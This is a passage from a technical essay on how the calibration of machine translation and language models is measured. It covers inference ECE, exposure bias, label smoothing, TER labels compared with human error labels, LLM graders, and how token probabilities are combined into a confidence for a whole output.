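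The disagreement therefore comes mostly from testing different models. Most of Kumar and Sarawagi's models were recurrent networks, and the Transformer, which its developers had trained with label smoothing, had the lowest error. Kumar and Sarawagi also used weighted ECE, which includes the runner-up tokens, whereas Müller and colleagues and Wang and colleagues scored only the top token. It is fair to call Transformers trained with label smoothing well calibrated under teacher forcing, but not the translation models of 2019 in general.

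### Does exposure bias explain the gap?

Wang and colleagues attribute the jump from 1.39 to 15.83 points to exposure bias. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. In training, the model predicts only from reference prefixes.
2. In use, it predicts from its own prefixes, which contain mistakes and other wording that differs from the training text.
3. Its probabilities are less reliable after such prefixes.
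4. Its calibration error is 1.39 points on reference prefixes and 15.83 on its own.
5. Nothing else that matters differs between the two measurements.

The first two premises are uncontroversial. The third is plausible, though the size of the effect has been disputed. The fourth is the measurement. The fifth is false because the correctness rule and the way tokens are selected both change along with the prefix.

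The correctness rule alone can make a perfect model look overconfident. Suppose human translators write "turned down" 60% of the time and "rejected" 40% of the time, and the model's probabilities match these frequencies exactly. Its teacher-forced ECE is 0. When it generates its own text, it chooses "turned" at confidence 0.6, then "down" at confidence 1, since nothing else can follow. The reference contains "turned down" in 60% of cases, so each word is marked right only 60% of the time. Over the two words the ECE is 20 points, all of it overconfidence, although the model has made no mistake and met no unfamiliar prefix. Its confidence in "down" is conditional on "turned" coming first, while the label depends on a reference that may say "rejected" instead.

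Word order can produce the opposite error. Suppose translators put "yesterday" first in 60% of cases and last in the rest. The perfect model opens with "yesterday" at confidence 0.6. TER counts the word as correct every time, because TER allows it to be moved to the end, so the model appears underconfident by 40 percentage points. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues found low-confidence tokens to be underconfident, particularly in Japanese, where phrases can go in many orders, and in the first third of the sentence, where the choice of order is widest. They attribute the pattern to the amount of training data, which may also be right, and the experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

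Beam search adds to the overconfidence by favouring candidates whose probabilities are too high, as with "It's ok". In the 2020 study, widening the beam from 10 to 100 raised the inference ECE of every model, which is consistent with this. The increases were small, between 0.2 and 1.8 points, and a beam of 10 already involves a good deal of selection.

Isolating the effect of the prefix would require knowing what a human translator would have written after the model's own words, which no reference contains. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by using a language model in place of the human. They trained a smaller model on text sampled from a larger one, so the larger model's next-word probabilities could serve as the true ones after any prefix. Then they measured how far the smaller model's probabilities were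 from the true ones, first after prefixes from the larger model and then after its own. The distance was at most 3% greater with its own prefixes, and it did not grow as the prefixes went from 20 to 60 words. Shuffling the words of the prefix raised the distance by almost 90%, which shows that the method could detect the effect of a damaged prefix.

He and colleagues also asked people to rate continuations of Wikipedia articles. Raters scored continuations of human-written prefixes about 1% higher for quality and about 3% higher for consistency with the preceding text than continuations of the model's own prefixes. They concluded that exposure bias may be an overestimated problem, and that models can recover from a bad prefix instead of accumulating errors.

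Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They treated text generation as imitation learning, for which there are theoretical limits on how fast errors can build up. If a model makes an average error of *ε* per step on human-written prefixes, its total error over *T* steps of its own writing lies between *Tε*, if errors do not build up, and *T*<sup>2</sup>*ε* in the worst case. They tested the smallest version of GPT-2, using a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia in place of a human writer. Over texts of up to 512 tokens, the total error grew almost with the square of the length. The excess over *Tε* depended heavily on the decoding method.

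| Decoding method | Error in excess of *Tε* |
|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 70% |
| Greedy | 61% |
| Top-*p* sampling, *p* = 0.94 | 49% |
| Plain sampling | 39% |
| Top-*k* sampling, *k* = 100 | 35% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the set-up. He and colleagues mainly used plain sampling and short passages, where one would expect the least trouble. The set-up cannot explain all of it, since Arora and colleagues still found a 39% excess with plain sampling. The two groups also measured error differently. Arora and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the model's, which has no upper limit and becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to a likely word. He and colleagues used distances with a fixed maximum, so a few very bad steps count for less.

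Neither study measured calibration or covered translation, where the source sentence helps keep the output from drifting and a typical text has a few dozen tokens instead of hundreds. But as a rough guide to scale, if the largest excess in the table, 70%, carried over in proportion, it would raise a calibration error of 1.39 points to only about 2.4, still far below 15.83. Exposure bias probably contributes something to inference ECE, but the correctness rule is a more likely source of most of the gap.

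If mistakes built up along the sentence, overconfidence should be more common towards the end, but Wang and colleagues found no such trend. This is only weak evidence, because whether a token counts as overconfident again depends on its bin, not its position.

### Label smoothing, dropout and model size

Training methods change the calibration error. Wang and colleagues retrained their English–German model with and without label smoothing and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. They also proposed graduated label smoothing, in which a first model, trained the ordinary way, estimates the confidence of each token in the training data. A second model then trains with a smoothing rate of 0.3 on tokens where that confidence was above 0.7, no smoothing where it was below 0.3, and the usual 0.1 in between.

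| Label smoothing | Dropout | BLEU, beam 10 | Inference ECE, beam 10 | BLEU, beam 100 | Inference ECE, beam 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 23.03 | 25.49 | 22.90 | 26.46 |
| Standard | No | 24.51 | 14.99 | 24.58 | 15.97 |
| None | Yes | 27.52 | 20.75 | 26.93 | 22.57 |
| Standard | Yes | 27.65 | 14.26 | 27.68 | 14.75 |
| Graduated | Yes | 27.76 | 5.07 | 28.07 | 5.23 |

The fourth row is the standard model. Its ECE here is 14.26 instead of 15.83, presumably because these figures come from a different test set, which the paper does not name.

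Changes in calibration correspond only weakly to changes in translation quality. Compared with the first row, dropout alone raises BLEU by 4.5 points and lowers ECE by 4.7, while label smoothing alone raises BLEU by only 1.5 points and lowers ECE by 10.5. Graduated smoothing lowers the standard model's ECE from 14.26 to 5.07, but BLEU only rises from 27.65 to 27.76. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gains in BLEU are marginal and suggest that ECE measures something BLEU does not.

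The benefit is clearer with the wide beam. Without label smoothing, the BLEU score of the model with dropout falls by 0.6 points when the beam grows from 10 to 100. With standard smoothing the score does not fall, and with graduated smoothing it rises by 0.3. This agrees with Kumar and Sarawagi's account of how miscalibration harms beam search, though calibration may not be the only reason. Müller and colleagues used temperature scaling to lower the teacher-forced ECE of a Transformer trained without smoothing to 1.8 points, slightly better than the smoothed model's 1.9, but its BLEU score remained lower.

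The same experiment seems to show a drawback to the graduated model. Wang and colleagues also report the share of tokens in overconfident and underconfident bins. The overconfident share fell from 39.7% with the standard model to 29.1% with the graduated model, but the underconfident share rose from 14.1% to 31.6%.

But the share depends on the threshold for calling a bin miscalibrated, which is itself an ECE. The graduated model has 60.7% of its tokens in bins whose gap is at least the threshold, so its ECE must be at least 0.607 times the threshold. Its ECE was 5.07 points, so the threshold was at most 5.07 / 0.607, or about 8.4 points, which is well below the standard model's ECE of 15.83. Wang and colleagues do not say what threshold they used, but most likely they judged each model by its own ECE. If so, a bin with a gap of 7 points counts as miscalibrated for the graduated model and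 as well calibrated for the standard one. The rise to 31.6% therefore suggests that the remaining errors are split about evenly between overconfidence and underconfidence, where before they were mostly overconfidence, but it does not show that underconfidence became worse in absolute terms.

An inference ECE of 5.07 is also not necessarily better than 14.26, because training to reduce inference ECE can make next-token probabilities less accurate. The perfect model in the "turned down" example had an inference ECE of 20 points. Reducing that to 0 would require lowering its confidence in "down" to 0.6, although "down" is certain after "turned". Wang and colleagues do not report the teacher-forced ECE of the graduated model, which would show whether its next-token probabilities became less accurate.

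Larger models translated better but were somewhat less well calibrated. Increasing both the encoder, which reads the source, and the decoder, which writes the translation, from 6 layers to 24 raised BLEU from 27.65 to 28.86 and inference ECE from 14.26 to 14.99. Doubling the width of both gave a BLEU of 28.66 and an ECE of 16.09. Enlarging only the encoder raised BLEU more (to 29.09 for the deeper version and 28.97 for the wider one) and ECE less (to 14.28 and 14.83). Wang and colleagues infer that large decoders worsen calibration. The differences are all under two points, with no indication of how much the figures vary between training runs, and the largest model had 264 million parameters, so the trend can't be assumed to hold for current systems.

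### Later use

A few studies have adopted inference ECE. Meng and Monz (2024) used it in *Disentangling the Roles of Target-Side Transfer and Regularization in Multilingual Machine Translation* to study English–German models that also learn to translate into other languages. A model trained on only 100,000 German sentence pairs was badly overconfident. Adding a small amount of data in distant languages such as Russian reduced its inference ECE, mainly by lowering confidences above 0.9. Adding ten times as much data as the German set also reduced it, but mainly by making the translations more accurate. ECE can therefore fall because confidence drops or because accuracy rises, and only higher accuracy gives the user a better translation.

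Outside translation, *Quality-agnostic Image Captioning to Safely Assist People with Vision Impairment* (2023) used the TER labels to check word confidences in automatic photo captions. The check has practical value because a user who cannot see the photo has little besides the caption to rely on.

Lee, Cheung and Zhang (2022) developed the smoothing idea further in *Adaptive Label Smoothing with Self-Knowledge in Natural Language Generation*. They set the smoothing rate for each token by how concentrated the model's probabilities were, and took the softened targets from the best earlier version of the same model. On German–English, ECE fell from 12.98 points to 1.76, compared with 6.43 for standard smoothing. They do not say how they decided which tokens were right, so these may be teacher-forced figures. They also tested a penalty on confident predictions, which improved BLEU by 1.15 points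 but raised ECE to 48.19 because the model became severely underconfident.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation*, gave confident predictions less smoothing, whereas graduated smoothing gives them more. They estimated confidence with a small extra network instead of using the token probabilities. Their method raised English–German BLEU from 27.40 to 27.75. If opposite methods both improve BLEU by a few tenths of a point, the improvement is poor evidence that either works through calibration.

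More recent work on translation keeps the model's own output but replaces the TER labels with human ones. Lu and colleagues had already done this on a small scale, marking the words of 200 Chinese–English translations as right or wrong and leaving out doubtful cases. They found that 35.8% of the wrong words had high probabilities and 24.9% of the right words had low probabilities.

Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, used translations from English into five languages, with faulty passages marked by professional annotators. They recorded the probability of each output token, given the tokens the model had already written, and sorted these probabilities into ten bins. Averaged over the languages, ECE was 15 points for Aya23 and 10 for Llama3-70B, two open language models from 2024. For both models, ECE was highest in Japanese, at 27 and 14 points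 respectively.

These averages are close to the 2020 figure, but Llama3-70B was underconfident wherever it was miscalibrated, while the 2020 models were mostly overconfident. The models, languages and labels all changed, so the comparison does not show which of them caused the difference. Marashian and colleagues suggest that when several translations are acceptable, the model divides its probability among them, so each one receives less than its chance of being right.

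## What counts as correct

A confidence of 0.7 in a word can mean a 70% chance that the reference has this word, or a 70% chance that the word is acceptable to a competent reader. Next-token training aims at matching the reference, whereas people who use a translation want to know whether its words are acceptable. Papers on calibration often call both "correctness", although the same model can be perfectly calibrated for one and badly calibrated for the other.

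Suppose four synonyms fit a gap in a sentence equally well, translators use each a quarter of the time, and a model gives each a probability of 0.25. Whichever synonym the model writes matches the reference 25% of the time, so the calibration error against the reference is 0. A reader would accept any of the four, so the model is underconfident by 75 percentage points when measured against acceptability. Next-token probabilities can't be calibrated for both here, because acceptability would require a probability of 1 for each synonym, and the four probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

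The choice of target can also reverse the diagnosis. With TER labels, the earlier output "yesterday the committee turned down the plan" had an ECE of 15.7 points, but a bilingual reader might accept all seven words.

| Confidence | Words | Right by TER | Gap (points) | Right by the reader | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 15 over | 4 | 10 under |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 17 over | 3 | 50 under |
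| All | 7 | 4 | ECE 15.7 | 7 | ECE 27.1 |

The model has gone from overconfident to underconfident without any change in its output or its probabilities.

The "turned down" example showed that TER labels on generated text don't cleanly measure agreement with the reference either, so an inference ECE based on them measures something between the two targets.

### Competition between wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, gave this problem its usual name. Different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", share a fixed amount of probability, so each gets less than the idea as a whole. They were studying multiple-choice questions, where the model may put probability on a good answer that isn't among the options. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as

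$$\mathrm{SFC}=\sum_{\ell}\bigl(P(G_\ell\mid x)-P(\ell\mid x)\bigr)$$

where *ℓ* is an answer option and *G<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the set of all its synonyms, including *ℓ* itself. If one of the four synonyms above is the only option listed, the loss is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, the same 75 points as before.

The 2023 paper also shows when losing probability to unlisted strings doesn't affect accuracy. If the lost probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options, reassigning it can't change which option wins. It can still change calibration, though. Suppose option A has probability 0.60, option B has 0.25 and unlisted strings have 0.15. A wins however the 0.15 is reassigned, but the model's confidence in A's meaning could be anything from 0.60 to 0.75.

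Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, found evidence of the effect by comparing transcription and translation in OpenAI's speech model Whisper. A recording has one correct transcription but many correct translations. Most of the tokens Whisper chose when transcribing had probabilities close to 1, but when it translated, the probabilities were much more spread out, often over several leading tokens. In one translation from Vietnamese, three reasonable options shared most of the probability: a comma, "like" and "such as".

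Their remedy is to add up the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They sort the tokens by probability and look for the last steep drop, for instance one of more than 30% that also exceeds a small fixed amount. If the output token is above the drop, its confidence becomes the total probability of all the tokens above the drop. The four synonyms would each get a confidence of 1.

Over 14 tests, the average correlation with quality scores was 0.09 for the probability of the whole output and 0.29 for the new score, which adds up the probabilities of the leading tokens at each step and averages the totals. Part of that gain may come from removing a length penalty rather than from handling synonyms, because the baseline multiplies token probabilities and so gives long outputs lower scores. The gain over average token entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, was only 0.07.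 The method also assumes that the leading tokens are all acceptable. If a model giving directions assigns 0.5 each to "left" and "right", their total is 1, but the word it writes is wrong half the time.

### TER labels against human labels

*Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) measured how far TER labels are from a reader's judgement for one set of translations. It used *MLQE-PE* (2020), a dataset in which people had corrected machine translations of Wikipedia sentences. In that dataset, a word counts as right if the editor kept it and wrong if the editor replaced or deleted it. For the comparison, professional translators marked the errors in the same machine translations without seeing the corrected versions. Two translators marked each sentence, and if they disagreed, the sentence went to another pair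 until two agreed.

The last two columns of this table show the hypothetical gap between confidence and accuracy if the model's average confidence had been 0.80.

| Language pair | Wrong by TER | Wrong by translators | Gap with TER labels | Gap with translators' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 28.2% | 9.6% | 8 points over | 10 points under |
| English–Chinese | 54.3% | 16.6% | 34 points over | 3 points under |

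In a separate set of 1,000 English–Chinese sentences, TER found only 5 without an error, whereas the translators found 499.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Editors often replace a word with a better synonym or reorder phrases to polish the text, and TER then marks the original words as wrong. When a whole clause is wrong, translators mark all of it, while TER counts stray matching words in it as right. Part of the difference also comes from the translators' instructions to ignore minor mismatches such as synonyms and punctuation. That's a reasonable definition of acceptable, but a stricter one would have narrowed the gap.

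These percentages don't carry over directly to inference ECE. The TER procedure of Wang and colleagues moves runs of words before labelling them, so reordering should cause fewer words to be marked wrong. Synonyms should cause more, because the references Wang and colleagues used were independent translations, whereas an editor who corrects a machine translation usually keeps much of its wording.

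The number of edits is also a poor guide to how serious an error is. Deleting "not" from a sentence, for example, takes one edit and reverses the meaning. *MLQE-PE* includes a translation that people rated poor although it needed very little editing, and one that they rated highly although the editor changed a lot of it.

### Token confidence against human error marks

Marashian and colleagues avoided TER labels in their June 2026 study of Aya23 and Llama3-70B, citing Yang and colleagues. They instead used human error marks from WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual machine translation competition, where annotators had highlighted minor and major errors, and they counted both kinds as wrong. The two models were the only open large language models in that data, and the five target languages were Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. Each model had 634 annotated translations per language.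 The researchers used 100 of these to design prompts and choose thresholds, and tested on the other 534.

They compared the token probability with the normalised entropy of the whole next-token distribution and with the confidences that the models stated when prompted. F1 here measures how well each signal finds wrong tokens. It combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

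| Signal | ECE, Aya23 | ECE, Llama3-70B | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 15 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Normalised entropy | 6 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Stated for each word, in verbal grades | 12 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Stated for each word, as a number | 26 | 24 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Random guessing | – | – | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Entropy has the lowest ECE, but probably because it stays close to full confidence almost everywhere, on text that is almost all correct. The bottom row gives the F1 from flagging tokens at random, as often as errors really occur, which roughly equals the share of wrong tokens. So about 4% of Aya23's tokens and 6% of Llama3-70B's were wrong. A system that reported a confidence of 1 for every token would therefore have an ECE of about 4 points on Aya23 and 6 on Llama3-70B, about as good as entropy's 6 and 5. Entropy does carry some information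 about errors. It gave a randomly chosen right token higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and token probability did about equally well.

The same error shares help show whether the token probabilities were too high or too low. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so it can exceed a bin's accuracy by at most the share of wrong tokens in that bin. Across all bins, overconfidence can therefore add no more to ECE than the overall share of wrong tokens. For Aya23, this means that at most about 4 of the 15 points come from overconfidence and at least 11 from underconfidence. For Llama3-70B, the same calculation attributes only 4 of the 10 points to underconfidence with certainty, but its reliability diagrams also indicate underconfidence.

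One of their examples shows why low probabilities are a poor guide to errors. Either Aya23 or Llama3-70B translated the mock-archaic English "Plougheth mine feeldes" into Russian as "My fields are being irrigated". The annotators marked only the last word as wrong. The first word, "My", was right but had a probability of 0.09. The wrong word consisted of four tokens with probabilities of 0.17, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89. The last three were high because the first token made the rest of the word nearly certain. Human labels remove the penalty for synonyms, but they still apply to the whole word, while each token's confidence depends on the tokens before it.

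In principle, the existence of other possible wordings should not lower a model's stated confidence, because the question is about one given translation. But the stated confidences were also too low and had almost no correlation with the token probabilities. The prompts did not tell the models that they were judging their own translations.

### When people disagree

Human labels also contain errors. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (2021) says that marking errors in detail is very slow and that annotators agree fairly little. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) measured this disagreement on translations into Italian and Dutch, corrected by six professional editors per language. Predicting one editor's changes from another's gave an average F1 of 0.41 (range 0.34 to 0.47), compared with 0.32 for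 token probability and 0.27 for a random score.

These editors were correcting text, not marking errors, so some of their disagreement was about style. Still, an F1 well below 1 does not by itself mean that a confidence signal is bad, because another professional wouldn't get close to 1 either. Sarti and colleagues also found that the ranking of error-detection methods could change depending on which single annotator was used, and they recommend using several.

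When several annotators judge the same item, a majority vote often decides what counts as correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can give a high ECE to a classifier that matches the distribution of human judgements exactly. The paper uses sentence pairs for which 100 people each decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. It considers a hypothetical classifier that gives each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. This classifier's top answer is always the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only 75%. Its ECE is therefore 25 points, worse than the 14 points of RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier.

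The problem comes from taking a vote. If each pair were instead labeled with one randomly chosen person's answer, the imagined classifier would be perfectly calibrated. A single reference translation is this kind of label because it records what one translator happened to write. The ECE formula also works with fractional labels. If four of six annotators accept a word, its label can be 0.67, and calibration then means that the model's confidence matches the chance that a randomly chosen annotator would accept the word.

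Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the share of people who gave each answer. For each item, they take half the sum of the absolute differences. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's error on this measure only from 26 points to 22, while its ECE fell from 14 to 3. Applying the measure to a text generator would require many people to continue the same prefix, and few datasets provide this.

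Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that the share of people who choose an answer is not the probability that the answer is correct. If 10% of people say the Earth is flat, a model that gives "flat" a probability of 0.10 reflects how common the belief is, despite the evidence against it. The objection is sound for questions of fact, but it has less force for questions of wording, such as whether "turned down" is acceptable, because these are settled only by the judgement of competent readers.

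Some researchers argue that much of what is called miscalibration is a category error, because a model's token probabilities describe what it will say, not how likely it is to be right. Someone asked to predict a coin that lands heads 60% of the time should always answer "heads". A model trained to give the best answer should therefore put nearly all its probability on "heads", which makes it look nearly 40 points overconfident. This may explain the gap, but ECE still correctly measures it for anyone who uses the probabilities as confidences.

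Concentrating probability on the best answer pushes a model toward overconfidence, while spreading it over synonyms pushes the model toward underconfidence. In the WMT24 translations, the spreading evidently mattered more, since both models were mostly underconfident. Wagner and Abend recommend that models state probabilities explicitly, but acknowledge that such statements are often poorly calibrated today. The ECEs of 24 and 26 points for stated probabilities in the table above support this.

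### More than one reference

Extra reference translations seem an easy way to approximate acceptability. The usual rule counts a word as correct if any reference contains it. For the four synonyms, the chance that the model's choice appears in at least one of *k* independent references is 1 − 0.75<sup>*k*</sup>.

| References | Chance of a match | Apparent underconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
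| 1 | 25% | 0 |
| 2 | 44% | 19 |
| 4 | 68% | 43 |
| 10 | 94% | 69 |

Each new reference moves the measurement from the first target towards the second, so ECE figures based on different numbers of references are not comparable. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) describes the set of correct translations as large and usually unknown, so the references will never cover all of it. If the label is instead the share of references that contain the word, the expected match stays at 25% however many references there are, and adding more only makes the estimate less noisy.

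Matching each word against any reference can also mark nonsense as correct. If the references are "rejected the proposal" and "turned down the proposal", every word of "turned rejected the proposal" has a match. Aligning each output with only its closest reference avoids this.

### Graded scores and cut-offs

For longer texts, automatic metrics usually give a score instead of a right-or-wrong verdict. Computing ECE requires knowing how often outputs are right, so evaluators pick a threshold and count everything above it as right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend reusing each field's existing correctness criteria, with a standard threshold where necessary, but thresholds vary between studies. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists four studies that set the threshold for the word-overlap score ROUGE-L at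 0.5, two that tried values from 0.1 to 1.0, and one that used 0.3 for a similar score.

ROUGE-L, in its usual form, scores an answer higher for containing the reference's words in order and lower for extra words. If the reference is "Shakespeare", the answers "William Shakespeare" and "Not Shakespeare" both score 0.67 and would be marked correct at a cut-off of 0.5. "Hamlet was written by William Shakespeare" scores 0.29 and would be marked wrong even at a cut-off of 0.3. Santilli and colleagues found that the cut-off that best matched human judgements depended on the task and on how wordy the answers were.

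ECE depends on the score cut-off above which an answer counts as correct. Suppose a model gives ten answers with confidence 0.7, and nine score above 0.3, seven above 0.5 and four above 0.9. The model is underconfident by 20 points at a cut-off of 0.3, calibrated at 0.5 and overconfident by 30 points at 0.9. Anyone who reports such an ECE should therefore report it at several cut-offs.

Another option is to keep the graded scores and require only that outputs with lower uncertainty have higher quality on average, which *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) proposes as rank-calibration. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this works directly with scores such as ROUGE. But halving every confidence leaves the ranking unchanged, so a rank-calibrated confidence of 0.7 can't be read as a 70% probability. In *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores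 in Text Generation*, Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025) also settle for a correlation with quality, and say that graded outcomes still need a measure comparable to ECE.

### Models as graders

Many evaluators now ask another language model whether an answer is right. Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of grading answers to factual questions and had four people judge each of 450 answers. Graders based on language models agreed most closely with the human judges, and most measures of word overlap or text similarity did much worse.

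They also found that a grader and a confidence score can share a bias. The probability of a whole answer falls as it gets longer, and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, tends to give long answers lower scores. Long answers then get low confidence and bad grades, so the confidence score seems to detect errors. The clearest evidence was that answer length alone, used as an uncertainty score, did about as well as more sophisticated methods under word-overlap grading but came last under model graders.

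Santilli and colleagues measured how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. They did not measure ECE, but the same bias can hide a calibration error. Suppose half of a model's answers are short, with confidence 0.9, and half are long, with confidence 0.3, and 90% of each group are right. The true ECE is 30 percentage points. If a grader rejects all the wrong answers and two thirds of the right long ones, the measured accuracy is 0.9 for short answers and 0.3 for long ones, so the measured ECE is 0.

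Grading errors unrelated to confidence do little harm to the separation measure, because they blur the results without favouring any method, but they do more harm to ECE. If a grader reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, a perfectly calibrated model with confidence 0.9 is marked right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, and appears overconfident by 8 percentage points.

According to *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), a model that compares two answers can be biased by their order, their length and the family of the model that wrote them. Model family matters most for calibration, because a model that grades its own output may mark its confident mistakes as correct.

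A sample of human labels makes it possible to correct for such errors. If a grader accepts a share *s* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, and accepts a share *q* overall, the true accuracy is

$$\theta=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With *s* = 0.95, *f* = 0.35 and *q* = 0.65, the true accuracy is 0.50. A bin with an average confidence of 0.65 would look perfectly calibrated under this grader's labels, although the model is overconfident by 15 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a correction based on human labels and provides confidence intervals. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected 90% intervals for how often one model beats another never contained the true value when the grader's bias was large.

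These corrections apply to overall accuracy or win rates. ECE uses the accuracy of each bin, and a grader may well be more lenient towards confident answers, so *s* and *f* would have to be estimated separately for each bin from human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for the other's.

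### The case for a single reference

Despite these problems, labels from a single reference have advantages. Once the reference exists, they need no further annotation, the same output always gets the same label, and new output can be labeled too. The WMT24 error marks, by contrast, apply only to the translations that the annotators saw, and a retrained model will produce different ones. Dinh and Niehues avoided this problem by computing their own models' probabilities for translations that other systems had produced. This makes old labels reusable, but it doesn't test a model on its own output, as inference ECE is meant to do.

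Single-reference labels are therefore most useful to a developer who compares versions of one system on the same test set with the same decoding. The developer hopes that the labels understate accuracy about equally for each version. For example, if readers would accept 90% of the words from both versions and TER accepts 70%, the labels understate both accuracies by 20 points. An equal error like this cancels out when the developer compares the versions' signed gaps (confidence minus accuracy), but not when they compare ECE.

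| Version | Average confidence | Signed gap, readers | Signed gap, TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −10 points | +10 points |
| B | 0.90 | 0 points | +20 points |

If all the words in each version have the same confidence, ECE is the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy. B is then better calibrated according to readers, and A is better calibrated according to TER. By both measures, B's signed gap is still 10 points higher than A's. A developer who relies on a single reference should therefore report average confidence and accuracy alongside ECE, and have people label a small sample from each version to find out which single-reference gap corresponds to a gap of zero for readers.

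The sample also shows whether the labels are equally harsh on each version. A version that paraphrases more freely will match the reference less often even if its translations are just as good. For languages with little training data, Marashian and colleagues advise against using TER labels at all, because translations into those languages have more errors and trustworthy labels are needed most there.

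## From token probabilities to one confidence for the whole output

People accept or reject a generated text as a whole. Someone deciding whether to run a database query needs one confidence for the query, not forty for its tokens. Evaluators usually build that number from the token probabilities in one of four ways. With *p<sub>t</sub>* for the probability of the output's *t*-th token and *T* for the number of tokens, they are

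$$\text{product}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t,\qquad \text{geometric mean}=\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Bigr)^{1/T},\qquad \text{arithmetic mean}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t,\qquad \text{minimum}=\min_t p_t$$

The geometric mean is the product of the token probabilities, corrected for length. All four measures lie between 0 and 1, but that does not necessarily make them the probability of any event.

- **Product:** the model's probability of that exact text. If it wrote many outputs by plain sampling, this text would make up that share of them.
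- **Arithmetic mean:** the probability that a token picked at random from the output is right, provided the token confidences are calibrated.
- **Minimum:** the probability that the least certain token is right. The whole output is equally likely to be right only if everything else is right whenever that token is.
- **Geometric mean:** in general, not the probability of any event. It is the probability each token would have if all were equal and the product stayed the same. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls this correction for length an ad hoc solution, though a widely used one.

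The product is never larger than the minimum, the minimum never larger than the geometric mean, and the geometric mean never larger than the arithmetic mean. The choice alone can therefore make the same system look underconfident or overconfident. Here are two outputs of 20 tokens each:

| Token probabilities | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nineteen at 0.99, one at 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
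| Twenty at 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

If the first output is a payment instruction and the doubtful token is the amount, the instruction has at least a 70% chance of being wrong, yet both means are above 0.9.

The geometric and arithmetic means also depend on how the vocabulary splits words into tokens. A word that is a single token with probability 0.7 scores 0.7 by every method. If another vocabulary splits it into three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 1 and 1, the product and the minimum stay at 0.7, but the geometric mean rises to 0.89 and the arithmetic mean to 0.90.

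### Calibrated tokens, miscalibrated outputs

Good calibration token by token does not carry over to whole outputs. Suppose a model writes outputs of 20 tokens and gives every token a confidence of 0.95. Half the inputs are easy, and every token is right. The other half are hard, and each token is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Overall 95% of tokens are right, so the token-level ECE is 0. The product is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%, but the share of outputs with no mistake is

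$$0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.90^{20}\approx 0.56$$

The product is too low by 20 percentage points. The other three scores are all 0.95, which is too high by 39.

A token accuracy of 95% in fact says very little about whole outputs, because everything depends on where the errors fall.

| Where the errors fall | Token ECE | Product | Outputs entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one in every output | 0 | 36% | 0% |
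| Independently, at the same rate everywhere | 0 | 36% | 36% |
| Only in the hard half of the inputs | 0 | 36% | 56% |
| All in 5% of the outputs, which are wrong throughout | 0 | 36% | 95% |

The product of the token confidences would be calibrated if each confidence equaled the probability that the token is right for this particular input, given that all the tokens before it are right. By the chain rule, the product would then be exactly the probability that the whole output is right. Token-level ECE only measures whether confidence matches accuracy on average, over a mixture of inputs and positions. In the easy-and-hard example, a run of right tokens is evidence that the input is easy, so after 19 right tokens the last one is right with probability 0.988, not 0.95. A model that could tell the inputs apart would give each token a confidence of 1 on easy inputs and 0.90 on hard ones, and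 its products, 1 and 0.12, would both be calibrated.

A model can also be miscalibrated on individual tokens but calibrated on whole outputs. The perfect translation model that wrote "turned down" where some translators write "rejected" had an inference ECE of 20 points. Its whole output has a confidence of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and matches the reference 60% of the time, so the calibration error for the whole output is 0.

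### When a correction for length helps

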